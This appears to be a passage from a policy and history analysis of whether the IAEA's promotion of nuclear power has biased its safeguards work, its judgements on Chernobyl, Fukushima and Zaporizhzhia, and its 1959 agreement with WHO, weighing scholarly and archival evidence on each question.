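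In all three countries, then, the government seems to have had its own reasons for wanting a bomb. Nobody has measured how much time the agency's training and equipment saved them. The State Department told GAO that no project in Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria had been shown to contribute to a weapons programme. GAO answered that nobody could be fully confident of this, given how little the agency revealed and how easily some skills transfer to weapons work. Both statements are reasonable, and the size of the effect remains unknown.

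Miller went on to test whether countries with nuclear power are more likely to start weapons programmes. His data cover 1954 to 2000, with one entry for each country in each year:

| | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year |
| --- | --- |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% |

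The lower half of the table makes nuclear power look bad partly because countries that can afford reactors are also richer and more industrial than average, which makes a bomb easier to build. Once Miller allowed for this, the odds in countries with reactors were about 1.4 times as high as elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold.

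These percentages are uncertain because so few countries have ever tried to build a bomb. They imply about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, only four of them in countries that had a power reactor or were building one. They also don't contradict Brown and Kaplow, because Miller deliberately left out research reactors and cooperation agreements. A state can receive years of help with uranium without ever starting work on a power station.

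He explains the weak link by arguing that openly building reactors makes a secret weapons programme harder to hide and more expensive to pursue. Foreign suppliers come and go, and spies know where to look. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were seeking weapons, analysts underestimated progress 15% of the time when the country had a power reactor or was building one, and 52% of the time when it had neither. When there was a reactor, they tended to err the other way, overestimating progress far more often. The United States also imposed sanctions on countries with reactors, finished or under construction, more than three times as often as on those without.

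Reactors also need fuel, which most countries have to import. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme. Most of them thought Taiwan had to give in, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards. This is a good argument for selling reactors on strict terms, but a weaker one for the IAEA's technical cooperation, because the leverage belonged to the United States.

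*Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) goes further and argues that outside help can damage a weapons programme. Its example is Yugoslavia, which took help from almost everyone under its communist leader, Josip Broz Tito. Yugoslavia received three research reactors, and by 1981 it had received more technical assistance from the IAEA than all but six other countries. Norwegian engineers taught Yugoslavs to reprocess fuel, and in 1966 staff at the country's main nuclear institute extracted their first small quantities of plutonium. In 1974 Tito ordered a weapons project, which made no significant progress before it ended in 1987.

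Yugoslavia had by then lost many of the people who might have built a bomb. Foreign fellowships gave young scientists a way out of the country, and some of the best never came back. By 1961 six of the seven men who had led its nuclear institutes in their first decade had resigned, and four had emigrated. Those who stayed could use their foreign contacts as protection. The physicist Ivan Supek was able to campaign against the government's nuclear plans for years, partly because he was too well known abroad to silence easily. While working in Norway, another physicist, Dragoslav Popović, had published a measurement on weapons-grade uranium that the nuclear powers had kept secret. He later moved to Vienna to direct the IAEA's safeguards, and helped to persuade Yugoslavia to accept them.

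Hymans himself thinks the programme failed mainly because of bad management. The government also opened its borders in the mid-1960s and halved the nuclear budget in 1966, so scientists would probably have left in large numbers even without fellowships. Most of the help came from other governments, and the IAEA played a smaller part. The Yugoslav case shows that help can set a nuclear programme back, but not that it usually does. A government that keeps its scientists at home, or holds their families there while they study abroad, faces much less of this risk.

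The statistical studies that Hymans reviews also disagree. Matthew Fuhrmann found that even routine cooperation between countries made weapons programmes more likely. Matthew Kroenig blamed only the transfer of sensitive technology such as reprocessing. Philipp Bleek's models supported neither conclusion. On this evidence, the case against the IAEA's programme is plausible for its fuel-cycle projects and weak for the rest.

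### Have inspectors gone easy on the countries they help?

The agency's worst failure came in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT, and throughout the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it had declared and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was acquiring the means to enrich uranium at other sites. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

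The US Central Intelligence Agency also missed this, though it had no technical cooperation programme to protect and much more freedom to look around than the IAEA did. In 1983 it reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". Its analysts assumed that Iraq would need a large reactor from abroad, so they were watching for the wrong thing. A wish to please its members might well lead an inspectorate to miss the same thing, but a mistaken assumption can have that effect too.

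The inspections after the war are even better evidence. The UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq, including undeclared sites, and other governments gave it intelligence. Within months, its inspectors had uncovered the enrichment programme. The agency still promoted nuclear power and still had the same Director General, Hans Blix. The comparison is not perfect, since a defeated state is easier to inspect and the Council was demanding results. Still, it suggests that before the war the inspectors had mainly lacked access and information.

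The agency's standard safeguards agreement allowed it to ask for a "special inspection", which could include places a state had not declared, but before the Gulf War it had never used this power to look for hidden sites. This may be partly because it wanted to stay on good terms with its members. It may also be because it did not know where to ask to look, since governments seldom shared their intelligence with it and its members had never wanted inspectors to search on their own initiative.

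Since then the Board has found several states in breach:

| State | How the hidden work came to light | When the Board found a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | Searches after the 1991 war | July 1991 |
| North Korea | IAEA samples and American satellite images | April 1993 |
| Iran | An announcement by an exile group in 2002 | September 2005, and again in June 2025 |
| Syria | An Israeli air strike in 2007 | June 2011 |

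The agency's handling of North Korea is its best defence. Inspectors finally got in in 1992, and their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Blix asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold the waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. An agency that cared most about keeping its members happy would have found it easier to accept North Korea's explanation. But the inspections came years late, because North Korea had put off signing a safeguards agreement and nobody could force it to sign.

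The agency was slower to draw conclusions about Iran. In November 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and other nuclear work for many years, but that there was so far no evidence linking this work to weapons. American officials objected strongly to the statement about evidence. The Board then waited almost two years before formally finding a breach. Promotion is a less likely explanation for this apparent leniency than the politics of the time. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran over its enrichment work and did not want to drive it away, and the war in Iraq had just shown what could follow from overstated claims about weapons.

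Promotion's influence is easier to see in the agency's aid to Iran. The agency continued Iran's technical cooperation without restriction until February 2007, 17 months after the Board found Iran in violation, and limited it only after the Security Council had acted. IAEA officials told GAO that the secretariat had no power to restrict help to a particular country, even one the Board had found in violation. The Board has this power under Article XII of the Statute, but it had not used it against Iran before the Council acted.

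Syria got similar treatment. In 2008, while inspectors were investigating the site that Israel had bombed, Syria asked the agency for help with a study for a nuclear power station. The United States and other governments called approval "wholly inappropriate" while Syria was not cooperating fully. ElBaradei thought it would be wrong to block the project before the agency had verified the allegations. The Board approved it that November, and the United States let it go ahead after the agency promised to monitor it closely.

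The IAEA found against Syria despite the aid. Inspectors visited the bombed site once, in June 2008, and found traces of uranium that Syria could not convincingly explain. Syria refused to let them return. In 2011 the inspectors concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board found Syria in breach. Iran received even more technical cooperation than Syria between 1997 and 2007, and the Board found against it too. In both countries promotion continued despite the inspectors' findings, but there is little sign that it influenced them.

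The four countries in the table are not enough to prove that inspectors are never lenient, because the table would not include a case they had deliberately overlooked without being found out. The Board also does not decide as a court would, because its members are governments. Many of them receive technical cooperation and worry that action against one developing country will later be used to justify restrictions on others. If promotion weakens oversight anywhere, it could well be in the Board's votes, where its influence would be very hard to separate from that of ordinary alliances and trade.

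The Board found against Iran for a second time on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The finding rested mainly on Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at places it had never declared, which inspectors had been asking about for years. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed Iran's main enrichment sites on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext, which is the opposite of the charge that it is too soft.

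Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency in July 2025. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several bombs if enriched further. In November the Board told Iran to account for the uranium without delay. By then, inspectors had been unable to check it for five months because they could not get into the sites where they believed it was.

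## Has promotion biased the IAEA's judgement of nuclear accidents?

On nuclear safety, the IAEA works through largely voluntary standards and invited reviews. Governments agreed on three new conventions after Chernobyl, including the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They made the IAEA that convention's secretariat but, as Hibbs points out, gave it no authority under the convention to make rules or check compliance. Resistance to binding standards was partly practical, since a binding minimum would be hard to raise later.

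The agency does have influence. Governments that sell reactors routinely urge their customers to host an IAEA review, and a country that refuses may appear to its own public to be hiding something. After an accident, the agency's opinion can shape what the world believes about the causes and the damage, but the agency has to base that opinion largely on what the host country tells it.

When the agency misjudges an accident, its role in promoting nuclear power is only one possible reason. The host country may have misled it, or scientists everywhere may have made the same mistake.

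### Who was to blame at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. In late August, Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA's Director General, wrote its report the following week. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" and features of the reactor that made the errors worse.

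INSAG-1 took most of its content from the Soviet presentations, which it called excellent. It did describe one serious design problem. The cooling water boiled in the core, and steam absorbs far fewer of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going than water does. At low power, therefore, more steam meant more power, which made still more steam. INSAG also warned that its conclusions were provisional and that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

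The Soviet delegation had left out a fault in the control rods. Each rod absorbed neutrons, but a length of graphite hung beneath it, with water below the graphite. When a fully raised rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could raise the power there before lowering it. Engineers had discovered this in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes but made none.

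Western analysts worked out the fault for themselves when some of them could not reproduce the Soviet figures for the power surge from steam alone. Soviet experts admitted it in 1987, at another conference in Vienna. INSAG published its revision five years later. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, concluded that lowering the rods had probably been a decisive factor in the explosion. It also withdrew or changed several charges against the operators:

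| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
| --- | --- |
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, although it should have |
| They broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could permit this, and had; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
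| They left too few control rods in the core | True, but they probably did not know how few, or why it mattered so much |

The 700-megawatt rule had come from remarks Soviet experts made in the week after the 1986 meeting. But INSAG-7 still considered the operators' critical actions badly judged, above all their decision to change the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one intended. It expressly declined to retract INSAG-1.

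Promotion does not explain the original mistake well. The Soviet Union had put 15 reactors of this type into operation, so it had a motive to blame the staff of one of them rather than the design. Promoters of nuclear power elsewhere could defend it just as well by blaming the design, which Western countries did not use. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals both stressed how different their own reactors were and endorsed the Soviet account of human error. INSAG's members depended on the Soviet Union for their facts and had a week to write their report. Still, they knew that other explanations were possible and, by their own later admission, "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios".

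The delay in correcting it is harder to excuse. Anyone who attended the 1987 conference could have learned that the rods were faulty, yet the agency did not revise its main report on the causes until November 1992. INSAG may have been waiting for better evidence, much of which came from two later Soviet investigations. A critic complained in Nuclear Engineering International that the revision, INSAG-7, repeated an error about the cooling water that he had reported to the Director General in 1987. But INSAG-7 was a substantial correction, and the agency published the two Soviet reports with it, so readers could compare INSAG's conclusions with the evidence.

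### The International Chernobyl Project

By 1989 many people near Chernobyl no longer believed what officials told them about their health. The Soviet government planned to relocate people who would receive more than 350 millisieverts over a lifetime, and the Byelorussian Academy of Sciences objected to this threshold. In October the government asked the IAEA to assess both its plan for letting people "live safely" in contaminated areas and the protective measures it had already taken.

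The IAEA organised the International Chernobyl Project with WHO and five other international bodies. A committee of 21 scientists directed it under Itsuzo Shigematsu, who headed the institute in Hiroshima that studies survivors of the atomic bombs. Some 200 experts from 25 countries volunteered, and they had about a year. According to the IAEA's overview of the findings, *The International Chernobyl Project* (1991), they were to check existing Soviet assessments rather than start a long study of their own.

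The project covered about 825,000 people who were still living on contaminated land. It left out the people who had moved away and the workers who had cleaned up the site, some of whom had received much higher doses. Fred Mettler, the American radiologist who led the health work, later defended this choice in the IAEA's *Bulletin*. He argued that nobody could reduce the doses the workers had already received, but the residents were still being exposed and the government had to decide whether to move them. That is a sensible reason for studying residents first, but leaving out the other groups meant that the project could reveal little about the health effects of the accident as a whole.

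Doctors examined 1,356 people in contaminated villages and towns and in cleaner ones nearby. They found a lot of illness in both groups, but "no health disorders that could be attributed directly to radiation exposure". Blood counts, children's growth and thyroid function were similar in the two groups. Anxiety was widespread, and 72% of adults in the contaminated places wanted to leave, compared with 8% in the cleaner ones. The doctors judged the distress wholly disproportionate to the biological danger, though they did not dismiss the fears as irrational.

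The examinations had almost no chance of detecting a rise in childhood thyroid cancer, which normally affects about one child in a million each year. The teams measured nearly 800 children aged two to ten. Even if the disease had become a hundred times as common, they could have expected less than one new case among those children in ten years. Only hospital records and cancer registries could have shown the increase.

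Local doctors were already seeing an increase in thyroid tumours among children. Figures from the historian David Marples show two cases among Byelorussian children in 1986, four in 1987 and five in 1988, then 29 in 1990 and 59 in 1991. Doctors in Byelorussia and Ukraine told the project's team about cases in 1990, but Baverstock and Williams (2006), in *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On*, report that the team apparently did not follow them up. The project's overview said that "only hearsay information relating to such tumours was available", though it did predict that thyroid tumours in children might show a detectable increase "in the future".

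### Science or reluctance?

Specialists at the time expected a longer delay between radiation exposure and these cancers, and some evidence suggested that the exposure might not cause them at all. Nuclear accidents release large amounts of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid. Swedish studies of patients given iodine-131 for diagnosis or treatment had found no significant increase in thyroid cancer. But almost none of those patients were children, whose thyroids turned out to be far more sensitive.

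Scientists outside the agency were sceptical too. In September 1992 the journal *Nature* published two letters reporting the increase in Belarus, one from a team that included Keith Baverstock of WHO and the pathologist Dillwyn Williams. Within weeks it printed three cautious replies. Valerie Beral and Gillian Reeves of Oxford suggested that screening might be finding small tumours that would never have caused symptoms. Shigematsu, writing with an American official, called the data limited and preliminary. None of the replies disputed the number of cases.

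But the project's forecast makes this defence less convincing. Its *Technical Report* predicted that most of the extra thyroid cancers would occur in children, so the team had good reason to investigate early reports of such cases. Mettler quoted that forecast in 1996 as evidence that the project had seen the danger. It predicted that thyroid cancers would almost double over 70 years in an imaginary settlement of 10,000 people, whereas the rate among children in the worst-affected part of Belarus rose from about 0.5 cases per million a year to more than 130. The two figures cover different groups, but the project had clearly expected a much smaller and slower increase.

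A later IAEA article overstated the project's forecast, claiming that it had predicted a significant increase in affected children "after a few years". In 1991 the overview had said only that there "may be" such an increase in the future, and the *Technical Report* had referred to "the decades to come".

The Soviet government, which hosted the study, and the agency both had reasons to favour reassuring findings. The government wanted to know whether it could avoid moving large numbers of people, and a promoter of nuclear power would welcome a report that the accident had done little physical harm. When the agency presented the findings in May 1991, Byelorussia and Ukraine called them over-optimistic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Problem Minimal, Study Says* (1991). By then, the central government and the republics where people were falling ill wanted different things from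 the study.

Baverstock and Williams think that promotion did affect the agency. They recall that senior IAEA officials were "antagonistic" in the following years towards reports linking thyroid cancer to the accident, and argue that such news was unwelcome to a body with close links to the industry and a mandate to promote nuclear technology. They are well informed but hardly neutral, since they had signed one of the letters that others doubted. They also criticise the agency's 1996 conference in Vienna for failing to call for a properly funded, long-term study of all possible health effects. That failure may reflect reluctance, but money was short, and several other organisations that could have started such a study had spent years competing with one another.

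At that conference the agency accepted the link. A report in its *Bulletin* called the evidence very strong and said there was no other plausible explanation for the increase. This was about four years after the letters in *Nature*, and not much later than the field as a whole accepted the link. Mistaken science and a study too small to correct it therefore best explain the original misjudgement. Promotion is a more plausible explanation for the failure to pursue the early reports and the hostility that followed, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the scientists who turned out to be right.

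### Kate Brown's archival case

The American historian Kate Brown goes much further. For *Manual for Survival* (2019), she worked in 27 archives, carried out 40 interviews and found Soviet health records that Western researchers had not used. She argues that international organisations ignored evidence of widespread illness from low doses of radiation. In *The secret history of radiation*, Brown and Velmet present the charge that agencies dismissed local doctors' warnings to suppress a scandal over the nuclear tests that Western countries had carried out since the 1950s.

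Brown's most specific accusation concerns Mettler. She says he was shown slides of twenty thyroid biopsies in 1991 and confirmed that they were cancerous. The following year he published an article on thyroid nodules in the Chernobyl region that did not mention the biopsies.

In *Pseudo-Science and Potemkin History*, Launer (2025) replies that the article had fifteen authors and was not about cancer. The study used ultrasound to count nodules, and the article stated that ultrasound could not reliably tell benign nodules from malignant ones. Launer, who worked for 25 years as a translator and interpreter for the American nuclear sector, does not deny that Mettler saw the slides. His reply explains why the twenty cancers were not among the study's results, but not why the article's discussion left them out, when they were highly relevant to whether the accident had begun to cause cancer.

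Launer's argument against a wider conspiracy is stronger. He doubts that the epidemiologists who replied in *Nature* were all working together to hide the truth, and he shows that Brown overstated a source. She cites Marples for a "first jump" in thyroid cancer in 1986, but Marples described a small increase, and any tumour found that year had probably begun before the accident. Drawing on nearly thirty years of research at Chernobyl, Smith (2020) calls her account "biased and misleading" in *Review of Manual for Survival by Kate Brown* because it ignores thousands of published studies. According to MIT News, Brown herself accepts that "a correlation does not prove a connection". Soviet clinics recorded more illness after the accident, but they were also looking for it much harder.

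Some evidence supports the motive Brown suggests. Baverstock and Williams report that by 1992 the US National Cancer Institute had finished recalculating how much radioactive iodine Americans had received from weapons tests in Nevada. The earlier estimates had been far too low. The institute did not publish its results until 1997, after a newspaper leak. But this evidence concerns an American institute, not the IAEA. Even if governments pressured the IAEA to protect themselves from lawsuits over bomb tests, the cause would have been the agency's dependence on powerful members, which would exist whether or not it promoted reactors.

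Brown's archival evidence therefore strengthens the case that experts knew about the thyroid cancers earlier than they acknowledged, but it does not establish that the agency concealed a much larger epidemic. Estimates of the accident's death toll still differ widely, partly for reasons unrelated to concealment.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

In June 2007 an IAEA team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, at the government's invitation. The regulator belonged to the economics ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The reviewers praised Japan's legal framework as comprehensive. They judged the regulator "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy branch, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. They were more critical of the overlap between the regulator and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission, and asked Japan to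 clarify each body's role.

Four years later, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut off its cooling, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident was much harsher about Japan. Rentetzi, in *The Politics of Radiation Protection*, quotes the foreword by Yukiya Amano, then the agency's Director General. Amano blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable". He added that regulators had not challenged this assumption and that it had not always been clear where authority lay.

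The point about authority showed that one of the 2007 criticisms was right. The point about unchallenged assumptions undermined the praise, because a truly independent regulator should question whether the plants are safe. Amano, a former Japanese diplomat, criticised his own country bluntly. But he described the assumption as one held "in Japan", which left open why visiting experts had not challenged it either.

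The way such reviews work explains much of this. The 2007 team's job was to compare laws and procedures with the IAEA's standards, not to calculate tsunami heights. It relied on what its hosts told it, and a much harsher review might have discouraged other governments from inviting a team. The IAEA's own promotional role may also have made the arrangement in Tokyo look less strange. The agency housed its safety and energy departments under one director, so its reviewers were not well placed to insist that Japan separate the two, as Japan did after the accident. However, there is no published evidence that this influenced them.

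After the accident, the agency's staff proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews. Powerful member states defeated the plan, according to Hibbs. The proposal suggests that the agency was not trying to shield the industry from scrutiny, but it is consistent with a wish to promote nuclear power, since the agency had just seen how much damage one accident could do to the industry everywhere.

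### Treated water and a plant at war

The agency's review of the water stored at Fukushima is a more recent test. Japan planned to filter the water, dilute it and release it into the Pacific. The filters remove most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a "negligible" effect on people and the environment. China strongly objected, and the releases began that August.

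This verdict suits a promoter of nuclear power, but a body with no promotional role could also have reached it. Japan's limit for tritium in the diluted water was 1,500 becquerels per litre, well below WHO's drinking-water guideline of 10,000. There is more reason to criticise what the agency did not examine. Its standards require a government to show that the benefits of exposing people to radiation outweigh the harm. Japan asked for the review only after deciding on the release, so the agency did not assess that decision, including the choice not to store the water for longer. As in 1990, the government that requested the study had largely determined its scope.

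The IAEA has drawn attention to the danger at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, Europe's largest, since Russian troops seized it in March 2022. It has done so even though shellfire around the plant is bad publicity for nuclear energy. That September, after its first visit, the agency called the situation "untenable" and asked for a protection zone around the site.

The IAEA did not say who was firing at the plant. In the discussion published by Rentetzi and colleagues, the historian Melina Antonia Buns points out that the fourteen-member team had no authority of its own and depended on the goodwill of the Russian forces occupying the site. The agency could have lost its access if it had named the attacker, whichever side it named.

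## What does the 1959 WHO–IAEA agreement require?

WHO took part in the International Chernobyl Project, but the IAEA organised it. Critics who distrust the project's findings often ask why the UN's health agency let an atomic energy agency take the lead, and many blame the 1959 agreement. In 2000, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an American anti-nuclear group, claimed in *Conflicting Mandates, Co-Opted Studies* that WHO cannot start a programme on how nuclear energy affects health until it has discussed the plan with the IAEA and won its agreement. A comment article in The Guardian (2009) called this requirement "an effective veto" over anything WHO does about nuclear power.

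The agreement has thirteen short articles, most of them about routine matters such as statistics, staff transfers and office space. The dispute over the agreement concerns four passages.

### The disputed passages

The official English text is in WHO's *Agreements with Other Intergovernmental Organizations*. In Article I.2, WHO recognises that the IAEA has "primary responsibility" for encouraging, assisting and coordinating research on peaceful atomic energy and its development and practical use. This is "without prejudice to" WHO's right to concern itself with "international health work, including research, in all its aspects". In legal drafting, "without prejudice to" means that recognising the IAEA's responsibility does not reduce WHO's right. In 1957, during United Nations talks on the UN's own agreement with the IAEA, diplomats discussed whether to add a similar reservation to protect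 the UN's rights.

Article I.3, the consultation clause, binds both organisations equally. If either proposes to start a programme or activity on a subject in which the other "has or may have a substantial interest", it must consult that organisation about the plan and try to settle any differences "by mutual agreement". No article defines a substantial interest or specifies who decides whether one exists.

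Article III.1, the confidentiality clause, lets either organisation withhold information from the other if sharing it would betray the confidence of a member state or anyone else who supplied it, or would "otherwise interfere with the orderly conduct of its operations". The organisation that holds the information judges whether either condition is met.

This clause covers only what the two organisations must give each other. It doesn't stop WHO from publishing its own findings, although NIRS treats it as a limit on what WHO can tell the public. It could still hamper a WHO study. If a government gave the IAEA radiation measurements from around a damaged reactor and asked it to keep them secret, the IAEA could refuse to pass them on, and WHO would have nowhere to appeal. The second ground is vaguer, and an organisation could try to use it just to avoid embarrassment.

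Article XII allows either side to request a revision, but both must agree to any change. If they cannot agree, either may end the agreement on 31 December of any year by giving notice by 30 June. WHO could therefore end the agreement without the IAEA's consent in about six months if talks failed in June, or in almost eighteen months if they failed in July.

### What is standard and what is stronger

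The UN Economic and Social Council's *Review of the Agreements between the United Nations and the Specialized Agencies* (1974) counted fifteen agreements like this one between UN organisations, dating from 1947 to 1965, and found that all followed the same pattern. The IAEA signed seven of them, with partners that included UNESCO (education and science), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN's maritime organisation, then called IMCO.

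| Agreement | Whose primary responsibility it recognises | Duty to consult | Ending it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO–WHO, 1948 | WHO's, for medical research and education | If in doubt about who should do what, "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement" | If the two cannot agree on a revision |
| IAEA–UNESCO, 1958 | The IAEA's | Before adopting a programme or starting an activity | Any year, with notice |
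| IAEA–ILO, 1958 | Both | Same as UNESCO's | No provision |
| IAEA–WHO, 1959 | The IAEA's | On proposing a programme, "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement" | If the two cannot agree on a revision |
| IAEA–FAO, 1959 | The IAEA's | Same as UNESCO's | No provision |
| IAEA–IMCO, 1961 | Both | As early as possible, and before the programme is final | Any year, with notice |

The confidentiality clause is standard for the IAEA. Almost the same words appear in its agreement with UNESCO, which is in the UN Economic and Social Council's *Inter-Agency Agreements and Agreements between Agencies and Other Inter-Governmental Organizations* (1958), and in its agreements with all its other partners of the period. But WHO had not accepted such a clause before. Its 1948 agreements with the ILO, FAO and UNESCO provided for "the fullest and promptest exchange of information", subject to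 arrangements for protecting confidential material, and none gave the holder of information an express right to decide for itself what to withhold.

Recognition of the IAEA's primary responsibility for peaceful atomic energy is also standard, but the agreements differ in what the partner received in return. Those with the ILO, the civil aviation organisation and IMCO recognise the partner's primary responsibility in its own field. WHO's agreement does not, although health is plainly its field. It instead contains a reservation covering all international health work. The reservation in UNESCO's agreement is narrower, listing teaching, the spread of information, pure research in nuclear physics, and the study of social problems that atomic energy might cause.

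The consultation clause is the main difference between WHO's agreement and the IAEA's agreements with other specialized agencies. The IAEA's General Conference approved five of these agreements, including WHO's, on 1 October 1958. The IAEA's *Textes des accords conclus entre l'Agence et des institutions spécialisées* (1960) prints all five, and only WHO's mentions mutual agreement. The other four require only that each organisation consult before it adopts a programme. IMCO's agreement, in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Relationship Agreements with Specialized Agencies* (1962), provides for consultation earlier in the planning but does not mention mutual agreement either.

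WHO had used the phrase before, in its 1948 agreement with UNESCO, where WHO had primary responsibility, as the IAEA did in 1959. The phrase may therefore have come from WHO, perhaps to restrain a new agency that was about to move into medicine, but there is no direct evidence of who proposed it. The 1959 agreement requires the two organisations to seek agreement whenever one has a substantial interest in the other's work, even if it is clear whose job the work is. This is broader than the UNESCO agreement, which required it only when the two were unsure how to divide their responsibilities.

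### Could the IAEA stop a WHO study?

Suppose WHO wants to find out whether children living near a nuclear power station get leukaemia more often than other children.

The consultation clause would almost certainly apply, because the IAEA has a substantial interest in results that could affect public support for nuclear power everywhere. WHO would have to tell the agency its plans before starting.

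If the IAEA objected to the study, WHO would have to treat the objection seriously, whether the IAEA had a good reason (for example, that the comparison group lives near a chemical works) or simply did not want the study. WHO should answer the objection, consider changing the design, and perhaps set up a joint committee, which Article V allows. The IAEA could also ask for the dispute to go on the agenda of WHO's Executive Board or the World Health Assembly, and could send a non-voting representative to argue its case there.

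If the two still disagreed, the agreement would not require WHO to do anything more. It provides for no arbitrator or waiting period, and it has no rule that a programme lapses when the other side objects. WHO would keep its right to do health research under Article I.2, so it could start the study. The IAEA could respond by withholding data under the confidentiality clause or by asking to revise the agreement.

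The wording gives some support to those who see a veto. The drafters added words to WHO's agreement that they left out of four others approved on the same day, so the added words ought to mean something. Mutual agreement is the only outcome mentioned in those words, and one could infer that the work must wait until both sides agree.

But even without a veto, WHO's agreement requires an organisation to try to reach a settlement, whereas under UNESCO's it could inform the other of its plans, hear the reply and carry on. International courts have long distinguished a duty to seek agreement from a duty to reach it. In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice advised that Lithuania and Poland, which had undertaken to negotiate, were not obliged to reach an agreement. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, ruled in 1969 that states with a duty to negotiate must do so seriously,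 and that a state fails to do this if it insists on its own position without considering any change. By that standard, WHO would break the agreement if it announced the leukaemia study as settled and refused to discuss it, but not if it went ahead after serious talks had failed.

The agreement's drafting also suggests that neither organisation can veto the other's programmes. The drafters made revision of the agreement subject to "agreement" between the two organisations and provided for what would happen if they failed to reach it, but they wrote no such provision for a disputed programme. It is also hard to believe that anyone intended a veto, because it would work in both directions. WHO could block any IAEA programme that might affect health, including much of the agency's work on reactors, and UNESCO would have held a similar power over some of WHO's medical projects since 1948.

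The agreement therefore does not legally subject WHO to a veto, and WHO could leave the agreement if it did. But the clause sets no limit on how long the talks may last, so an objector can legitimately use it to slow a project down. The IAEA could also have a good deal of influence without a legal veto. It may hold data that WHO needs, and WHO's leaders may prefer to drop a project rather than quarrel with an agency whose members mostly belong to WHO too. In its 1974 review, the UN Economic and Social Council warned that informal arrangements between UN bodies often mattered as much as formal ones. WHO denies that the agreement has held it back, but the agreement's wording alone cannot show how WHO has behaved.

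### WHO's early claim to radiation

WHO began working on radiation before the IAEA existed. In 1950 an international congress of radiologists recommended that WHO take up radiation protection as a worldwide health problem. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a body of specialists that recommends dose limits, repeated the request in July 1953. Austria then formally asked WHO to draw up exposure rules for workers and the public. A WHO report of January 1954 went further and proposed legally binding rules for all member states that would protect whole populations, including people living near nuclear installations.

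WHO's Executive Board discussed the idea later that month. Its Constitution lets WHO make binding regulations in only five areas, such as quarantine and the labelling of medicines, and radiation is not one of them. Two members, including the American H. Hyde, strongly opposed the proposal as an overreach. The Director-General, Marcolino Candau of Brazil, replied that WHO could use its power to propose conventions on any matter within its competence. He thought no organisation was better qualified to protect public health.

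The United States had reasons to resist. It was testing nuclear weapons, and on 1 March 1954 its largest test so far spread fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. American officials saw worries about fallout as a political controversy outside WHO's purposes, and the United States was the main funder of WHO's technical assistance. It also had most of the experts. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons and promoted civilian uses of nuclear energy, had trained many of the world's radiation specialists, and much of its research was secret.

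These specialists soon became important in WHO's own programme. The Commission helped to run WHO's first international course on radiation protection, in Stockholm in 1955. John Bugher, who had directed its biology and medicine division, chaired an expert group on WHO's role in atomic energy. From 1958 Lowry Dobson, who also had links to the Commission, ran WHO's work on radiation and genetics. WHO still studied possible harm, including radiation's effects on heredity, and began collecting national protection laws as a basis for recommendations. But in January 1959, nearly five years after the proposal for binding rules, WHO had no such rules, and Candau reported that it was still gathering data for recommendations on maximum exposure.

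At the new IAEA's General Conference in autumn 1958, John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked the agency to set worldwide radiation safety standards. In May 1959 the World Health Assembly approved the agreement that recognised the IAEA's primary responsibility for peaceful atomic energy.

It is plausible that the United States moved responsibility for radiation protection away from WHO. American officials opposed a strong role for WHO, helped to design the IAEA and wanted it to set the standards. It is less clear that the 1959 agreement made the transfer final.

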